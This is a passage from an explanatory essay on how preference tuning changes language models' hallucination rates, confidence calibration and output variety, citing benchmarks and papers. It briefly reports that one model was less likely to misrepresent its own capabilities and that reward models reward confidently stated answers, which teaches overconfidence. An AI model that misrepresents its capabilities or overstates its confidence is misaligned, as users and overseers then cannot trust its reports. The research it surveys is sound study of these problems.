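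Reasoning doesn't always come with more hallucination, either. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart that accompanied GPT-5, compares four models on real users' prompts, with web search available. The reasoning model o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong, about the same as the 12.9% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length. In the next generation, the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% wrong, compared with 9.6% for the faster gpt-5-main.

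The same chart gives the number of correct claims per answer, which helps show whether a model avoided errors by saying less. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI describes as its successor, the share of answers with at least one major error fell from 22.0% to 4.8%, while correct claims fell only slightly, from 7.7 to 7.2. From GPT-4o to its successor, gpt-5-main, the share with a major error fell from 20.6% to 11.6%, but correct claims also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9.

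### Error rates in current models

Tests of the newest chatbots generally leave out base models, so they measure how often tuned models hallucinate but not how tuning changed that. One of the most useful is AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions from many fields, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. Scores run from −100 to 100, and zero means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. In the notation used earlier, the score is 100 × (c − w), so the confidence threshold for answering is 50%.

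In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models, led by Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, and Gemini 4 Carbon led a later ranking with 54.

A model's score and accuracy together show how often it was wrong. In that later ranking, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 46 and an accuracy of 68%, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% unanswered. The other leading models weren't among the three most accurate, which limits how high their accuracy could be and, for a given score, how often they could have been wrong.

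| Model | Score | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 44 | at most 65% | at most 21% | at least 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | at most 66% | at most 18% | at least 16% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | at most 66% | at most 12% | at least 22% |

Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first because it gave fewer wrong answers, not because it gave more correct ones. Of the questions Fable 5.1 didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer to about 69%, compared with at most 35% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

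Artificial Analysis calls this last measure the hallucination rate, and it can mislead when quoted alone. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that small knows relatively little, so it must have declined to answer nearly every question it would have got wrong. Declining those questions is an achievement, but it doesn't make the model a good source of facts.

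Rankings also change with the task. Hu and colleagues, who wrote the puzzles about similar scientists described earlier, also wrote 500 everyday questions, each with two options, one of them wrong but tempting. In one, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. The models couldn't abstain, and most of the mistakes were failures of common sense, so these rates aren't comparable with those for obscure facts.

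OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. The improvement was largest when the models had little time to reason. Because OpenAI chose conversations in which earlier models had failed, error rates on this test are much higher than in ordinary use.

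A more widely quoted number comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which lists an internal hallucination benchmark on which Astra scored 4.2% and Sol 12.2%. These scores probably don't measure factual knowledge. The announcement also says that Astra was three times less likely to misrepresent its own capabilities, which matches the gap between the two scores. If both figures come from the same test, the 4.2% is how often Astra claimed abilities it didn't have, rather than how often it gets a date or name wrong.

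The numbers also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the rates had dropped from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for Sol, then returned to their original values, all within two days. The change temporarily raised Astra's advantage from about threefold to almost fivefold. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card gives "barely any details" about the test, not even the number of questions.

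### Why newer models hallucinate less

Better human feedback is only one possible cause of such improvements, because several other things change between one product and the next. The simplest is how much the model knows. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to 70% of the questions it can't get right and abstains on the rest. If its accuracy rises from 57% to 68%, its wrong answers fall from 30% of all questions to 22%, even though it abstains no more often when it can't get the answer right. These are the highest accuracies that Artificial Analysis recorded in an early 2026 ranking and in its latest one, respectively. A larger base model, or one trained on better text, could produce the whole improvement.

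GPT-4's best-known factuality result has the same problem. *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives GPT-4 a score 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal factuality tests. But the GPT-3.5 models in that comparison were versions of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had also tuned. The result therefore compares two finished products, whereas the TruthfulQA comparison at least includes GPT-4's own base model.

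Web search and longer reasoning can also reduce errors without any change in preference tuning. A model that looks up a birthday doesn't need to remember it, and one that checks its work can catch a mistake before the user sees it. Companies have also changed the rest of training. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to work on everything from the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, but doesn't report how much each part contributed to the fall in factual errors. To measure this, a company would have to save a version of one model after each stage of training and test them all on the same questions, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2022.

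## Confidence: why tuned models can know less well how sure they are

Tuning made GPT-4 more truthful on TruthfulQA but made its confidence a worse guide to whether it was right. Critics of RLHF see this as damage. The result also seems to conflict with the truthfulness account, which argues that imitation teaches models to guess. Leo Gao set out that argument in general form in 2021, and it implies that rewarding a model for its answers should improve calibration. Whether the result and the account conflict depends on what "confidence" means and how researchers measure it.

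### Measuring calibration

To measure how far a model's confidence is from matching its accuracy, researchers usually sort its answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × | accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin |

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 40 of them it is 60% confident and gets 24 right, or 60%. On the other 60 it is 95% confident but gets 45 right, or 75%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is zero in the first bin and 0.20 in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12.

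A low ECE doesn't prove that a model's confidence is useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always reporting its overall accuracy. The model in the example got 69 answers right, so it could report 69% every time. Two other measures help detect this. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. AUROC, as before, is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

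| Confidence reported in the example | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on some answers, 95% on the rest | 0.12 | 0.233 | 0.58 |
| 69% on every answer | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 60% on some answers, 75% on the rest | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |

The overconfident model in the top row separates right answers from wrong ones as well as the corrected model in the bottom row. Anyone who knew about the overconfidence could correct for it by reading "95%" as "75%". So when ECE rises after tuning, the model may have become worse at identifying doubtful answers, or its confidence numbers may just have become inflated. ECE alone can't distinguish these. It also depends on how researchers choose the bins, so figures from different papers aren't directly comparable.

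### Three things called confidence

A language model picks its next word, or part of a word, using token probabilities. If the answer is a single letter, that letter's probability serves as the confidence. For longer answers the token probabilities multiply, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.35. Researchers often take the geometric mean instead, which gives 0.9 in this example.

A model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I'm 80% sure" or "very likely". These statements are part of the generated text, and they can be poorly calibrated even if the model's token probabilities are well calibrated.

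Agreement across repeated samples is the share of attempts that give the same answer. If a model names the same composer in eight of ten attempts, its confidence by this measure is 80%. For one-letter answers sampled without adjustment, agreement is just an estimate of the token probability. For longer answers, someone has to decide which wordings mean the same thing.

The three can differ. A model might name the same composer ten times out of ten while stating each time that it is only 70% sure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that chatbot users see only its text, so they depend on what it states and how much it hedges.

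### GPT-4 before and after tuning

A chart in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* compares the calibration of the base and tuned models' token probabilities. OpenAI gave both models the same part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and recorded the probability each assigned to options A to D. It then grouped the options by probability and checked how often those in each group were correct. The base model's points lie almost on the diagonal that marks perfect calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. The tuned model's ECE is 0.074, about ten times as high.

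As with GPT-4's TruthfulQA results, the chart doesn't show whether demonstrations or human preferences caused the change. Still, at least one defender of RLHF qualified their case because of the chart. After the GPT-4 report came out, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, the forum post that disputed Janus's original claim, added a note acknowledging that the report shows RLHF models spreading their probability over fewer completions.

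The chart is still the standard evidence more than three years later, partly because companies stopped publishing such charts. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on any of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### The case for always saying "probably"

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF who had worked at OpenAI, wrote the reply under *Mysteries of mode collapse* about the model that is 80% sure and should say "probably" every time. When the GPT-4 chart appeared four months later, he applied the same reasoning to it. A tuned model that has to answer "yes" or "no" will give the more likely answer every time, which looks like bad calibration on a chart of token probabilities, even if the model could still tell an 80% case from a 99% one.

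The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty supports this. Take questions with two options, A and B, where A is right with probability p, and suppose the reference model is perfectly calibrated. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so over many questions that the model can't tell apart, A earns p on average and B earns 1 − p. The tuned model's odds of answering A are then

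p / (1 − p) × exp( (2p − 1) / β )

With β at 0.1, a model that should be 60% sure of A gives it a probability of about 92%, and one that should be 80% sure gives it 99.9%. The reward here depends only on truth, not on human raters' approval, and it still ruins the calibration of the token probabilities. But the tuned probabilities retain the information about uncertainty in a distorted form, because they still rise with how sure the model should be. Anyone who knew β could work backwards from 92% to 60%.

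We would expect simple sharpening to leave the tuned model much better calibrated on options it gave 10–40% than on those it gave 60–90%, though one reader of the chart objected that sharpening doesn't explain this pattern. With four options, sharpening leaves an option at 25% unchanged if the other three are equally likely, and moves options near 25% only a little. Suppose tuning squared the probabilities and rescaled them to add up to one, and that the other three options share the remainder equally. An option now at 10% would have been at 16% before tuning, and one now at 40% would have been at 32%, but one now at 90% would have been at only 63%.

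Christiano conceded part of the critics' case. He thought the reward model probably gets the size of rewards wrong, so RLHF probably doesn't encourage accurate statements of confidence. He expected a tuned model's stated confidence to be less accurate than the base model's token probabilities.

### Asking a tuned model how sure it is

If the "probably" argument is right, a tuned model may be able to report uncertainty that its choice of answer no longer shows. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested this on five chatbots, using 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions from a set called SciQ, and TruthfulQA. Most of the companies didn't release token probabilities, so the researchers used agreement across ten samples as a substitute. They compared it with the confidence that the models stated when asked, either for a single guess or for four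 guesses with a probability for each. These are the ECEs on the science questions:

| Model | Agreement across ten samples | Stated, with one guess | Stated, with four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Just asking for a number made little difference here, and made both Claude models worse. Most of the improvement came from asking for alternative answers first. Psychologists had found that considering alternatives also makes people less overconfident. On the trivia questions one guess was often enough, and GPT-4's error fell from 0.078 to 0.024. Having ChatGPT reason step by step before answering made little difference. When it stated its confidence in a separate reply after its answer, its error on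 the science questions was 0.340 without the reasoning and 0.323 with it.

A better ECE didn't always mean that confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues also measured how accuracy improves as a model drops its least confident answers, on a scale where 1 is best. On the science questions, GPT-4 scored about the same with stated confidence from four guesses (0.815) as with agreement across samples (0.820). Claude 1 scored 0.786 with agreement but only 0.667 with stated confidence, although its ECE had improved. Part of that gap may come from the accuracy of the answers, since the most common of ten attempts is often more accurate than a single reply. Every model still had trouble with common myths, which TruthfulQA tests, and GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.198 there even with four guesses.

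These results support Christiano's main argument, because several models could describe uncertainty that didn't show in their repeated answers. The results don't settle whether tuning preserved this ability or created it, since the researchers never asked a base model to state its confidence.

Later tests are less encouraging, showing that stated confidence can beat a tuned model's other signals, but only on some models and questions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities on MMLU. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probabilities for Gemma 3 27B (18.4% versus 23.8%) and Qwen 2.5 14B (15.3% versus 16.7%), but a higher one for Llama 3.1 8B (13.2% versus 10.8%). In the test of fabrications described earlier, models from four families stated higher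 confidence in what they had made up than in their correct answers.

The chat format may cause some of the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an experiment in which tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when it came from the user. Researchers who test a tuned model only on its own replies will therefore find more overconfidence than if they had presented the same answers as a user's suggestions.

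### Rewards for honest confidence

Developers can train stated confidence directly, but the obvious reward encourages overconfidence. Suppose a model earns q points when it states confidence q and is right, and 1 − q points when it is wrong. If it has an 80% chance of being right, it earns 0.68 points on average by saying "80%" and 0.80 by saying "100%". A human rater who prefers confident right answers and hesitant wrong ones could teach overconfidence in the same way.

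A proper scoring rule is a reward that a model maximises, on average, by stating its true probability. It is strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. The Brier score with its sign reversed is an example. If the true probability is p, the expected reward for stating q is

−p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The first part doesn't depend on q, and the second is largest when q equals p. The model in the example now gets −0.16 for saying "80%" and −0.20 for saying "100%".

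A model trained only on this reward could score well by giving answers that were certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. In 2025, Damani and others therefore added a point for a correct answer. If the model's stated confidence matches its chance p of being right, the expected total is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model still does best by giving its most likely answer. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper, but adding a point for correctness to it would not always favor the most likely answer. An answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would score 0. That is more than the expected score for an answer with accurate confidence and less than about a 65% chance of being right.

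Others have tried to correct the reward model. Leng and others reported in 2025 that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that claim high confidence, whether or not the answers are good. RLHF with such a reward model teaches overconfidence even if raters never intended it. One of their remedies was to train the reward model on extra comparisons, in which a good answer ranks higher when stated with high confidence and a bad answer ranks higher when stated with low confidence. This reduced calibration error without much loss of performance. But the comparisons specify only which answer should score higher, not by how much, so they don't guarantee that a model with an 80% chance of being right will score best by stating 80%.

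Long answers need a different approach because they contain many claims, some more likely to be true than others. Band, Li and colleagues (*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, 2024) judged a text by whether it helps a reader make calibrated predictions. They had the base version of Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model then merged these into one paragraph, with confidence levels that matched how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the band Alt-J and 5% named Blur, the summary would express high confidence in Alt-J and mention Blur as a remote possibility. They then trained Llama 2 to imitate these summaries.

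Reinforcement learning came next. A simulated reader read the model's paragraph, then assigned probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer, so a probability of 90% earned −0.11, 30% earned −1.20, and 5% earned −3.00. A confident falsehood therefore earned a much lower reward than an honest list of possibilities. Scoring this way avoids the problem above because the reward depends only on the probability given to the correct answer, so the model can't gain by offering a false one.

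The resulting model was much better calibrated than models that Band and colleagues had tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies, which were not part of the training. So Gao's prediction can come true when training rewards calibration, which ordinary RLHF doesn't do. The experiment also shows that the variation in a base model's samples contains information about uncertainty, which the model can be trained to express in words. But because the experiment began with a base model, it can't show how much of that information remains after ordinary tuning.

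### Using the base model to correct the tuned one

The best evidence on survival comes from attempts to repair a tuned model's token probabilities without retraining it. The usual tool is temperature scaling. A model computes a raw score zᵢ for each option and turns the scores into probabilities, and temperature scaling divides every score by the same number τ first:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

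A temperature τ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together without changing which option ranks highest, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. Kadavath and colleagues had already found in 2022 that raising the temperature largely repaired the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF models.

Finding the right τ normally requires questions with known answers. Luo and colleagues estimated it from unlabelled questions by comparing the tuned model with its own base model, layer by layer. When the two models chose the same answer, their intermediate layers were nearly the same, but the tuned model's final confidence was higher. When they chose different answers, their early layers matched but they diverged sharply at one of the middle layers, so tuning had changed more than the final confidence.

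Copying the base model's confidence on every question barely helped, reducing Llama 3.1 8B's ECE only from 10.8% to 10.3%. If the tuned model has switched to a different answer, the base model's confidence is no longer a suitable target. The researchers therefore relied less on it where the split was sharper. On those questions they instead matched how evenly the two models' support for their chosen answers was spread across the layers after the split. The whole procedure yields one temperature per model, and gave these ECEs on MMLU:

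| Tuned model | Uncorrected | τ from the base model | τ from known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 16.7% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

Dividing every score by the same τ adds no information about which answers are doubtful. If it still removes most of the error, the tuned model's scores must already have differed between sure and unsure answers, and tuning had mainly exaggerated the differences. This fits the mask account better than the lobotomy account. It also agrees with Asaria and colleagues' finding that an answer's average log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in six chat models.

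The repair doesn't work equally well everywhere. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the temperature that Luo and colleagues derived from the base model reduced the ECE only from 11.3% to 9.2%. Most of their tests were also multiple-choice, with only a few possible answers. Tuning also seems to lose some information. Tian and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B's token probabilities were generally less well calibrated after RLHF, and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling can lower inflated confidence, but it does little to restore that separation.

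## Loss of variety: how large it is and which training stage causes it

The idea that tuning makes chatbots repetitive spread largely through Janus's 2022 essay on mode collapse, which compared OpenAI's base model davinci with the tuned model text-davinci-002. Janus prompted both for a random integer between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. With other wordings, the tuned model put between about 10% and 70% of its probability on its most likely number, and it still favoured some numbers when the prompt described rolling a fair die. It spread its probability much more evenly when the prompt looked like a Python session, so it hadn't lost the ability to do so.

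The model's stories also kept ending the same way. Janus gave it the opening of a comic forum post narrated by a lawyer hired by LaMDA, a Google chatbot, and in version after version the lawyer soon left. When Janus asked whether bugs are real, the model tended to reply that there is no one answer. Even when Janus changed words partway through the reply, the model often ended with the same sentence, which left the matter up to the individual. A commenter who reran the question found a milder pattern, with about 36% of replies hedging like this and about half saying straight away that bugs are real.

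Since text-davinci-002 was an SFT model, none of this was direct evidence about RLHF. But according to a comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Jan Leike said the top-rated outputs used to train text-davinci-002 came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have learned their lack of variety through SFT.

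Janus's essay also relayed an anecdote from Paul Christiano about reinforcement learning itself. OpenAI had accidentally trained a model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment, and every story it wrote ended in a wedding party. Once, it cut a story short and started a new one about a wedding. The anecdote shows that reinforcement learning can cause extreme collapse, but this model was rewarded for positive sentiment and trained much further than intended.

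### A failed replication and a problem of measurement

The forum post replying to Janus tested text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, and found that it didn't fixate on 97. Across several prompts for random numbers, the base model was not consistently more varied than the tuned ones. When the post's author gave the lawyer story to davinci, the base model, at a low temperature, the lawyer left in six of the first ten continuations, so that ending was at least partly a natural way to continue the text.

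The post measured variety by the entropy of the next token:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely and zero when one is certain. A commenter objected that this doesn't capture whether outputs have similar content. A model might have many ways to word each sentence and still end every story at a wedding. The commenter suggested comparing whole outputs by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The post's author had already tried this and given up because the embeddings placed similar completions far apart.

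Later work with better embeddings supports the objection. Karouzos and colleagues had the base model and tuned versions of Olmo 3 each write 16 stories per prompt. Between the base model and one of the final models, a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. If they had measured only wording, they would have concluded that tuning made the stories more varied.

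### Why a slight preference becomes a near-certainty

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains how tuning could narrow a model's answers. For any two answers, the rescaling factor cancels, leaving

π(y₁) / π(y₂) = [ π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ] × exp( (r₁ − r₂) / β )

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and one scores 0.1 higher. With β at 0.05, the best policy splits 88 to 12 between them. With β at 0.02, it splits more than 99 to 1. At a setting such as 0.001, the model effectively has only one answer left, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that this narrowing is the optimal solution to the objective developers set, so a better training algorithm won't help.

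Equal rewards don't solve this either, because they leave the original odds unchanged. If the reference model splits 90 to 10 between two correct methods, the odds stay at nine to one however low β is. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore add a bonus to good answers that the reference model rarely gives. To make two answers equally likely, the rarer one needs an extra reward of

β log( π₀(common) / π₀(rare) )

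In the nine-to-one case, with β at 0.05, that is only 0.11. GX-Chen and colleagues report that adjusting rewards this way increased variety without lowering quality. They also tested the common belief that the loss of variety comes from the direction in which the KL penalty measures the difference between two distributions, and found that both directions produced a concentrated target in common settings.

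Differences of opinion among raters can also create the reward gaps. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider raters who prefer one answer to another with probability p. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives the two answers a gap of log( p / (1 − p) ). If the reference model gives them equally often, the best policy's odds are

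( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

When β is 1, the policy matches the split among raters, so if 80% prefer one answer, it gives that answer 80% of the time. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80–20 split among raters becomes odds of about a million to one. At 0.01, even a 51–49 split becomes 98–2. On a question such as how best to reduce income inequality, the model would give the majority's view nearly every time, even without being told to ignore the minority.

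Amplifying the majority can help when a rater picks the worse answer by accident, because a model that follows the majority corrects the mistake. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably noise. But amplification can also stop the model from trying a second approach. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem that only coordinate methods can solve, when 60% of the preferred examples use a different approach. With β at 0.1, the model would use coordinates in fewer than 2% of attempts. It would have about a 16% chance of trying them at least once in ten attempts, compared with more than 99% if it kept the original 60–40 split.

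There is some disagreement about what to blame. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to maximising average reward and says the penalty merely opposes it. Both are right about part of the objective. The penalty breaks into two terms:

−β KL(π ‖ π₀) = β H(π) + β E[ log π₀(y | x) ]

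The first term rewards variety, and the second rewards answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. One number controls both terms, so developers can't encourage variety without also holding the model closer to its starting point.

Slocum and colleagues gave each term its own coefficient. They compared their method with DPO by having tuned versions of Mistral 7B write very short stories about a doctor and a relative. The DPO model often reused the same name, and in both printed examples a Dr. Amelia cares for her father. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied, but one of them turned into fragments of computer code. With the variety coefficient set to twice the other, the model wrote about different doctors and relatives, and much less of the text was garbled.

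The raters' taste may narrow the model further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that annotators systematically favour familiar text. A simple way to represent this is to add λ log π₀(y | x) to the reward, where λ measures how strongly raters prefer what the reference model already finds likely. For answers of equal quality, the best policy is then proportional to

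π₀(y | x)^(1 + λ/β)

If λ and β are equal, the power is 2, and a 60–40 split between two equally good answers becomes 69–31. If λ is ten times β, the power is 11 and the split becomes 99–1. Unlike the majority effect, this happens even if raters all agree that the two answers are equally good and just find one more familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* also proposes prompting the model to state a probability distribution, which avoids some of the collapse without retraining.

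These calculations show that preference tuning has a strong tendency to reduce the variety of a model's outputs, but not how much variety is lost in practice or whether SFT has already caused most of the loss.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The most detailed measurements come from the Olmo 3 study, which Karouzos and colleagues published in April 2026. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarising, mathematics, programming, story writing and questions on contested topics. For each prompt, they drew 16 outputs and measured the average distance between their embeddings.

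All the checkpoints start from the same base model. The Think line went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO and RLVR. The Instruct line started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint and went through a second round of SFT, on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, before its own DPO and RLVR. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

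| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

*Changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.*

SFT caused the largest loss in both lines. On average, 16 outputs amounted to about 3.4 distinct answers for the base model and about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models. Differences in sampling settings can't explain this drop, because the researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6. The base model's recommended setting is 1.0, but the lower temperature reduced its variety by only 11%.

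The Instruct line's SFT figure combines two rounds of training. The first left the model with 38% of the base model's variety. The second used a wider range of sources and raised that to 62%. SFT therefore removed variety with one dataset and restored some of it with another.

DPO removed more variety from the Instruct line than from the Think line, partly because the Think line had little left to lose. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because DPO also removed a larger share of the remaining variety, about 37% in the Instruct line and 11% in the Think line. The preference data also differed. The Instruct line's pairs included multi-turn conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged, so its loss can't be attributed to the tastes of human raters.

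The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO reduced variety by 63 points on a task about predicting what code does, but increased it by 21 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. RLVR then reduced variety on GSM8K by 37 points, probably because rewarding the correct answer favoured the most common way of reaching it.

The RL-Zero result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because these models also changed much less than the final Think model. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think model. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, so they had hardly learned to write differently. The experiment also used verifiable rewards, so it provides little evidence about reward models trained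 on human preferences. The loss of variety also differed by type of reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while one rewarded for working code kept 88%.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models were repetitive because they wrote out their reasoning. When the models answered directly instead, variety barely changed on most tasks. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights. Summaries don't fit this conclusion well, since their variety roughly doubled without the reasoning. But their quality also fell sharply, so some of the added variety may be errors.

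### How much of the loss is wrong answers

A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than to be right. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all outputs and once over the correct ones. If D is the variety of all outputs and D꜀ is the variety of the correct ones, the share of the loss that persists among correct answers is

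(fall in D꜀) / (fall in D)

On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, D fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.069 in the final Instruct model, and D꜀ fell from 0.196 to 0.058. The share is 0.138 / 0.222, or 62%. The remaining 38% of the loss came from removing wrong answers. (The paper's text gives these two percentages the other way round, but its own measurements support this reading.) The same calculation for the other tasks gives:

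| Task | Loss that persists among correct answers | Loss from removing wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 91% | 9% |
| MATH, algebra | 70% | 30% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 65% | 35% |
| MBPP (programming) | 62% | 38% |
| MATH, geometry | 60% | 40% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10% | 90% |

HumanEval is the clearest case of a harmless loss of variety. By another measure, based on program structure, correct solutions were about as varied before tuning (0.590) as after (0.593). But the base model solved few of these problems, and the comparison includes only problems with at least two correct solutions, so it may cover mainly the easy ones.

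On the other five tasks, more than half of the loss was real narrowing. Whether that matters depends on how people use the model. Taking the most common of 16 answers to a GSM8K problem raises the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%, because its answers are nearly all the same. The Think model's first answer is still more accurate than the base model's most common one.

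This method doesn't work on stories or contested questions, because they have no answer key. Sixteen stories from the base model amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with 2.6 from either tuned model. The AI judge still preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time. On contested questions, the Think model's answers had 78% less variety than the base model's. The embeddings show that the answers became more alike, but not which points of view disappeared.

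### Games that punish predictability

Some tasks require variety. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base with Meta's tuned version and with three checkpoints from the Tülu 3 recipe, which applies SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. West and Potts first asked each model 1,500 times for a random integer from 0 to 10. All the models chose 7 most often. The base model's preference was mild, but Meta's tuned version chose 7 most of the time. Among the tuned models, the SFT checkpoint was the closest to random.

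When asked for ten numbers at once, the tuned models looked more random than the base model because they spread their choices more evenly. But they had learned what people think a random sequence looks like, and they tended not to repeat any number. A random sequence of ten would have no repeats only about once in 650 tries. It would typically have about three, which was also the base model's most common number of repeats.

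West and Potts then had the models play rock paper scissors and a version of hide and seek in which the model picks a hiding place and its opponent searches one place. The opponent was a program that could read the model's probabilities and always played the best reply to the model's most likely move. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Player | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
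|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in all four columns, and DPO worsened the results in each. In rock paper scissors, DPO caused about 70% of the decline between the base model and the DPO checkpoint. In hide and seek, it caused about 40%, less than SFT. The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often do.

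In a small contest, human judges rated the base model's poems the most original every time, while tuning seemed to make poems more pleasant but less original. This result fits the idea that raters reward familiar writing. It also counts against Goldberg's suggestion that training a model by scoring its answers should leave it more varied than training it to imitate examples, at least for the preference data behind Tülu 3.

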